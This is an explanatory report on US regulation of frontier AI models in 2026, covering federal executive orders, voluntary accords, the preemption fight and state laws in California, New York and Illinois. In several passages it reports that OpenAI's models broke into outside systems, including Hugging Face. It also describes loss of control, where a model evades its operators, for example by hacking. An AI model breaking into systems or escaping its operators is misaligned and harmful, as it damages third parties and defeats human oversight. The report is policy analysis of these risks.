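# Regulation of frontier AI models with dangerous capabilities in the United States

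## What is a frontier model, and what would regulating its release mean?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. No federal statute in the United States governs the release of such models. Some states, California first among them, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Federal executive control is formally voluntary. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, under which developers may give the government early access to their most capable models. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House has chosen not to publish the terms of this access. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to both. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page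 set of voluntary safety commitments. If release were regulated, the government would decide who may use a new model, when, and under what conditions.

Four federal bodies have the main roles. The Commerce Department administers export controls and includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency for measurement and technical standards. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, and NIST (2025) describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for that purpose. The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as highly capable in cyber operations, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that the NSA is an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of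 Homeland Security, coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure and can issue security directives that bind civilian federal agencies.

CAISI is small for its task. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). An executive order of September 29 told agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), and the office now goes by CAISSI, though the older name is still more familiar.

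### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

In ordinary use, a "frontier" model is one that keeps up with the best models of its day. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this "a moving relative benchmark" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

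A law needs a firmer definition, since a developer has to know in advance whether the law applies to it. California's statute covers companies whose models took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a hundred trillion trillion basic steps of arithmetic) to train, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025). A company can calculate this number before it finishes the model. But the threshold stays fixed as the most advanced models improve, and the amount of computation used in training is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

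Under Executive Order 14409, a "covered frontier model" is one that the NSA director finds, based on classified tests, to be above a threshold of cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define the term. A capability standard is closer to what officials worry about, but the threshold is not public, so developers have to ask whether their models exceed it.

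The debate centers on three dangers. A model with dangerous cyber capability can find and exploit software flaws well enough to enable serious attacks. A model with dangerous biological capability could give someone without training the expert help needed to make or spread a pathogen. Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to notice or cannot stop it. This can happen without a user who means harm, which cyber and biological attacks usually require. The categories overlap in practice because a model may escape its operators' control by hacking. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

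Cyber capability is the main case here because it set off the events of 2026, which began in April when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos. It is also the hardest of the three to restrict cleanly, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Someone securing a program looks for a vulnerability, an error that lets an outsider do what the owner never intended. They often then write an exploit, code that triggers the error and so proves it is real, before writing a patch to fix it. An attacker also finds the vulnerability and writes the exploit, but skips the patch. A developer that trained its model to refuse the whole sequence would take a tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

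In February, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed expert survey, found that restricting harmful cyber uses can slow defensive work, such as building security agents that find flaws before attackers do, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It also found that AI was helping attackers mainly with preparation and was not yet carrying out attacks fully on its own. By June, however, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) was describing systems that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations "with minimal human input".

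Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), treats AI as a tool for both defending and attacking computer systems. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to validate software flaws and distribute patches, and tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who break into computers with AI. Defenders who get a model some weeks before everyone else can repair the flaws it finds before attackers have an equally good tool. This is the argument for "trusted partners", organizations that may use a restricted model before the public can. But only organizations that install the patches in time benefit, and small utilities and hospitals often struggle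 to do so. A head start probably helps less in biology, since vaccines and treatments take far longer to produce than a software fix.

### Forms of release, and which of them a developer can take back

A company may keep a model for internal use, with only its employees using it for research and programming. In a limited release, the company gives access to selected customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos this way, first to a small group of partners such as large technology companies and banks, and then in June to another 150 organizations. Most well-known models are available to the public through an app or a programming interface, but the weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work, stay on machines the company controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

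A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can still restrict the model after release by closing accounts, adding filters, serving fewer customers or switching it off. For example, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models became unavailable to the public as soon as the June export controls applied. Withdrawing a model does not undo what users have already done with it, so an attacker who used it to find a security flaw still knows about that flaw.

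A developer cannot recall open weights, because copies sit on computers it has no access to. A person with enough technical skill can undo the training and remove the filters meant to stop misuse, and some safeguards, such as account checks, are not included with the weights. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, noted in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. Stolen weights would pose much the same problem.

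American rules on release also give officials little control over a foreign developer that posts its weights online. According to a list kept by NIST, CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Officials can learn from such tests what the models can do, and the results can help defenders prepare, but testing doesn't enable anyone to withdraw a model that has already been released.

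A rule that takes effect at release may never apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask for an assessment while a model is still under development, but the period of government access, up to 30 days, runs before the date on which the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. A model that the company keeps for itself has no such date. This gap matters a good deal for loss of control, which can happen on the developer's own machines, though hardly at all for misuse by customers, since there are none.

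### The tools

The lightest tools are disclosure, incident reporting and audits, which produce information but leave the decision to release with the company. California requires developers to publish a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, and to post a report before they make a new one available, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Incident reporting covers what goes wrong afterwards; in California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company does what it has written down. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" and to have a committee of each board review the findings.

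Testing before release gives someone outside the company access to the model itself. Under agreements that predate the 2026 order, NIST could examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. But a test has limited value if nobody can act on a bad result. For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration combines testing with regulation. It crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards.

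Licensing goes further by making approval a condition of release. For example, a company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. No federal law requires similar approval for AI models, and section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out reading the order's testing provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

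Liability applies after harm has occurred, when the injured party sues. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, which the plaintiffs say violated a California law on computer access and fraud. They argue that OpenAI cannot use the model's autonomy as a defense. If courts agree, careless testing and release become more expensive for every developer. If they do not, older laws may not cover harm from models acting without a human's instruction. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from its chatbots.

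Two further tools, export control and purchasing conditions, use powers that the government holds for other reasons. Export control requires a license before a sensitive item or technology goes to foreign recipients. Commerce's action against Mythos and Fable on June 12 is an unusual example because it used a power over foreign access but also ended public access in the United States. Purchasing conditions use the government's position as a customer. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, to evaluate AI systems during procurement. A developer that does badly may lose federal business but can still sell to everyone else.

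### Who can enforce what

Most of these tools can take more than one legal form, and the form determines what happens when a company refuses.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | The official or agency it names, through the courts; private parties if it lets them sue | The legislature, or a court that finds it unlawful |
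| Agency rule | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency, with the penalties the statute provides | The agency by a new rule, the legislature, or a court |
| Executive order | The president | The president, over federal agencies | The same or a later president, or a court |
| Voluntary commitment | The companies that sign it | Nobody directly | Any signatory, by dropping it |

California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks the state's law, SB 53, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. Brookings, a research institute, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. A safety framework that a company wrote voluntarily may read much the same after such a law takes effect, but the company can then face penalties for abandoning it.

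An agency can bind private companies only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The Commerce Department's export regulations, for example, are agency rules that rest on an act of Congress, and a company that ignores them risks fines and prosecution. Congress has not given any agency power over model releases as such, so federal officials have had to use authorities that Congress created for other purposes.

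Executive orders direct government officials. Executive Order 14409 sets deadlines for federal agencies but only makes developers an offer they can decline. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks officials have misapplied it would have to sue under another law. Presidents can also easily reverse executive orders. Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order, which contained some similar tasks, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

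Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", and Duball noted that the administration announced no way of enforcing it at the signing. The text leaves room for turning its commitments into law later. The Federal Trade Commission may already be able to enforce them indirectly, since it can treat a company's broken public promise as deception of consumers. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA and left the commission out.

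A formally voluntary arrangement can still be hard to decline. Two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request, and the broad launch had to wait until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress calls this "de facto licensing", meaning government control over releases that works like a license without a law behind it. OpenAI agreed to the request, and the center's evidence that it did so for fear of similar treatment is circumstantial. A licensing statute would normally state the criteria for approval and let an applicant challenge a refusal in court, but in June OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no formal refusal to appeal.

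## Why is there no federal law on releasing frontier models?

The closest the United States came to a binding federal rule on frontier models was a reporting duty that President Biden created by executive order in 2023 and President Trump ended in January 2025. Since then, Republican leaders and the White House have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, without first putting federal rules in place. Disagreement over whether federal law should override state law, known as preemption, has become one of the main obstacles to passing any federal AI law.

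### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after several leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. It defined these as general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

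Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full capacity.

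The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Biden used it only to collect information. A company whose tests showed that its model could write working exploits had to share the results, but the reporting duty did not stop it from releasing the model the next day.

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three days later, he signed another order that promoted American leadership in AI and called for an action plan, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. He could end the reporting duty without a vote in Congress because it had never been enacted as law. The duty had been gone for more than a year when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos in April 2026. California's statute still uses the order's 10^26 threshold.

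### The moratorium that the Senate struck out

Meanwhile, states had passed nearly 100 AI laws by July 2025 and had nearly 1,000 more proposals pending, according to *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* in the libertarian magazine Reason. Most of the large technology companies wanted Congress to intervene. A pause on state AI laws was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and others, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

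In May 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. So Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains. In its final form, the condition applied to states that wanted part of a proposed $500 million in extra broadband funding, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House* (2025), so a state could have kept enforcing its AI laws by giving up that money. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the language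 released in late June put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut it to five years and exempted some state laws, but the deal collapsed on the final night of voting. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

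The vote count makes the opposition look more uniform than it was. Cruz voted to strike the provision he had written, and Blackburn had been ready to accept a shorter version of it. She objected largely because Congress had not yet passed protections of its own. Until it did, she said in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Her position leaves room for preemption once a federal law exists. House Republicans kept working toward preemption. By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block state enforcement, Quinlan (2025) reported in StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

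### The December 2025 order

With no bill likely to pass soon, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and deny some broadband money to states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that require models to alter "truthful outputs". After Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

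The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). Much of the rest of the plan ran late. On April 24, more than a month after the March 11 deadline, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) found that Commerce had not published its list or the broadband conditions, and that the trade commission had not issued its statement. The missing list also delayed other parts of the plan, because the communications commission's deadline depended on when the list was published.

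The executive order could not have voided a state law even if the administration had met its deadlines. State law gives way only to the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties, and agency rules that a statute authorizes, and the order is an instruction to federal officials. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order affects a company's obligations only after Commerce identifies a state law and refers it to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. Lathrop GPM advised its clients that state AI laws remain enforceable until a court rules or Congress acts.

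The lack of a federal AI law also makes these lawsuits harder to win. The government would normally argue that a state law conflicts with a federal statute, but California's law has no federal statute on frontier releases to conflict with. The order instead points the task force to the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce and to existing federal regulations. The funding threat is also limited, because Congress sets the terms of federal grants and the order restricts the broadband money only as far as federal law allows. The Federal Trade Commission would use a policy statement to tell companies how it interprets the law, but a judge could interpret it differently.

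The task force's first prominent case was in Colorado and had little to do with frontier releases. The state's law put disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies whose AI systems help decide on mortgages, student admissions and job applications. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that such laws "force AI models to produce false results". On April 27 a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the deadlines in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The legislature was already rewriting the law. The new version drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with nothing to decide, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Colorado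 Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

The administration thus got much of what it wanted in Colorado without a ruling on its arguments. How much the lawsuit contributed is unclear. Colorado's legislature had amended the law before, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium. A state that defended its frontier law in court would provide a much better test.

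Other states still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Many of the new bills were narrower than earlier ones, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). State lawmakers had begun to narrow their bills after governors rejected broader ones as too hard on the industry. Private pressure from Washington may also have had some effect. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked.

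### What the White House asked Congress to pass

The December order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House (2026) published on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. But they would not be able to regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalize a developer when someone else used its model to break the law.

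A ban on regulating development would probably displace most of California's SB 53, and the framework offers little to replace it. It recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also recommends that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers. It includes no requirement for developers to report anything, submit to tests or delay a release. If Congress had enacted the framework as written, the largest developers would probably have had fewer legal duties than before.

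Axios called the four-page document "more a list of priorities than a concrete, prescriptive plan" and noted that its contents would be hard to fit into one bipartisan bill. The document came out shortly before Anthropic's Mythos announcement, so it was soon out of date on cyber risk. The June order on testing filled part of the gap, but only with a voluntary program.

### Should federal law override the states?

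Supporters of a single national standard often begin with the cost of compliance. The December order warns of "50 different regulatory regimes" that would be especially hard on start-ups. This complaint is reasonable for laws like Colorado's original act, which covered many ordinary businesses, but much weaker for frontier models, since few start-ups train models large enough to fall under California's law. The number of state AI laws is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because many deal with chatbots for children or AI in hiring and don't affect whether a company may release a model.

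Republican leaders' most forceful argument is competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States "lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). A rule that delayed American models for months could help Chinese rivals that were not subject to it. But California's law does not delay American models, because a company with thousands of employees can do the required paperwork while it prepares a release. The longest legal interruption to an American frontier model in 2026 came from federal export controls in June.

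A better argument is that developers release the same model in every state, so a strict rule in one large state can determine what people everywhere get, including people who cannot vote there. States also lack the classified information that federal agencies use to judge cyber capabilities. These are good reasons for Congress to set the rules on release, but they do not show that California is breaking the law in the meantime. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike can survive such a challenge even if it has large effects in other states.

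Opponents of preemption mostly accept that a federal standard would be useful, but they object to removing state laws before one exists. Events since the moratorium vote support their position. Congress passed no law on frontier models in the fourteen months after the vote. If the House's moratorium had taken effect, states could not have enforced frontier laws during a year in which AI models broke into outside companies' systems, and the federal government would have had only voluntary arrangements in their place. A moratorium might have pushed Congress to act sooner, but it would also have removed one of the industry's main reasons to want a federal law, which is to replace the state ones.

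Waiting for a strong federal standard is also risky. State laws on frontier models require disclosure but do not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and wants independent testing and "real safeguards". If enough senators hold out for terms that the president will not sign, the country will have nothing stronger than its disclosure laws. A modest federal law that left state rules in place until its own duties took effect would avoid most of this problem, but it would give the industry less of what it wants, which may be why it has been hard to pass.

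### The deadlock of September 2026

By the end of summer 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then left Washington early and did not plan to return until after the November elections (McDaniel, NPR, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

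Trump's opposition was probably the largest obstacle. He called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Republican leaders had little reason to force a vote that would set their party against its president. Johnson said companies could police themselves. Even Tillis, who was about to retire and openly disagreed with the "hoax" remark, wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to put some of them into law later.

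A statute would also limit the president's freedom to deal with each company as he sees fit. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he was glad the administration was testing models informally but wanted "a little more process around it". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said her bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies.

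Members of Congress who wanted a federal law disagreed over whether it should preempt state laws. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft in June that combined safety duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the ban. One safety group said that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Dropping the ban would have risked losing Republicans who saw a single national standard as the bill's main purpose.

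The committees were also pursuing different bills. The House Science Committee had advanced a separate Obernolte bill in June to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on an unreleased bill with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that Cruz chaired, was not part of the talks. Other bills gave the lead to the Energy Department or new powers to Homeland Security. Different committees oversee these departments, so choosing between the bills also meant choosing which committee would have authority over AI.

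*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) cites a November report in The New York Times on rivalries between committees and concludes that these rivalries, not policy disagreements, were blocking a law. That conclusion is too strong for September, when the Speaker and the president both denied that Congress needed to act. The Democrats' gains in the November midterms will change who leads the committees in January 2027, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects those gains to bring more congressional oversight of AI companies. Trump will still be able to veto any bill Congress passes.

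## What do state laws require of frontier developers?

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan, and tell the state about the most serious incidents. None gives officials the power to approve or block a release.

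### How California got SB 53

California came close to a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. The bill would also have required them to hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. It would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* described further provisions, including a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department and identity checks on customers who bought large amounts of computing power.

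Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". He vetoed it in late September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them. A group of experts he convened then recommended a "trust but verify" approach, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call it in *Trust but Verify*. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims.

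Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, follows this approach. It has no shutdown requirement, no mandatory audits and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier version and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

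In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. An auditor might have asked about the irregular activity OpenAI had already detected in May, though an audit would not have contained the models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for a stronger SB 53. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, said they did not regret it, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal.

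### Whom the laws cover, and which risks

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) share most of their definitions nearly word for word. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, as do all of the civil penalties in California and New York.

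A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
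- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers expert help to someone making a weapon but not to a hacker, which leaves a large gap for dangerous cyber capability. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a power company's software and write the exploit, then directs the attack personally, the damage would arguably fall outside the definition even if it exceeded $1 billion, because a human supervised the model throughout. Companies can still address such misuse in their safety plans, but the statutes only clearly require them to plan for attacks that a model carries out by itself.

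### What developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also describe how the company weighs these matters when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law sets no particular standards for these practices. The Assembly's analysis describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" the company manages catastrophic risks, so a framework with high thresholds and weak safeguards could comply.

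Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially changed one. A small developer need only provide basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

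To "deploy" a model means to make it available to any third party for use, so even a limited release triggers the report. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not trigger it, nor does using the model only within the company. Large developers instead send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### Where the three laws differ

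| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
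| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York's law was originally much tougher. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). PYMNTS reported that it would have set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the Attorney General seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended text on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes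 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole act with one modeled on SB 53. It dropped the bar on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

New York kept one advantage over California in that its new office can write rules. The office can require more information from developers, such as what they learned after an incident, without new legislation. Large developers pay its running costs. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable rulemaking power, so the legislature has to change the state's definitions if they turn out to be too narrow.

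Illinois requires an audit, a provision that California had dropped twice. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires one. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company may not tie their pay to the result. They can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days. They check whether the company has followed its framework and the law's publication rules, but they need not judge the quality of the framework or test models themselves. Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state, which prevents cities from adding their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

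Whistleblower protection is important under these laws because officials have few other ways to learn that a company has broken its own framework. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

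SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility to this group. An engineer outside the safety team who notices something wrong would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law protects reports of lawbreaking, so it should protect a report that a company is ignoring its own framework, but it is less clear whether it protects a report of a danger that breaks no rule.

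Few other states have gone as far. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the sponsor of Michigan's is a Republican. Connecticut and Virginia passed a different kind of law, which creates a state-recognized system of independent AI auditors. California followed in September 2026 with AB 1405 and SB 813, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These laws are not specific to frontier models, but they could help increase the supply of auditors that a later audit mandate would need.

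### An example with two developers

Suppose two companies each finish training a model with more than 10^26 operations in early 2027, when all three laws are in effect. One had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. The other is a well-funded start-up that had $50 million. Internal tests show that both models can find and exploit flaws in software that hospitals and power companies depend on.

The start-up has to publish the basic transparency report when it releases its model. It doesn't need a safety framework, and the report doesn't need to mention the hacking tests. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents. But if it violates either of these last two rules, it doesn't face the civil penalties in California and New York, which cover only large frontier developers. A covered employee in California could still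 sue the start-up for retaliation.

California and New York require large frontier developers to assess their models under their published frameworks. Their transparency reports must summarize the assessments and results, but can leave out details that would help attackers. The developers must also send both states summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois require them to file a disclosure statement, and Illinois will require them to have an auditor in 2028.

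Neither company has to file an incident report about the test results, because discovering a dangerous capability is not an incident under these laws. SB 53 also does not require them to warn the makers of the vulnerable software.

No state could stop either release under its frontier law. The large company would face a penalty if its framework promised to hold back such a model until certain safeguards were ready and it released the model before then. In California, the maximum penalty for that violation is $1 million, or 0.05 percent of the company's revenue. The company could also change the framework before releasing the model. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so the public might not learn of the change until after the release.

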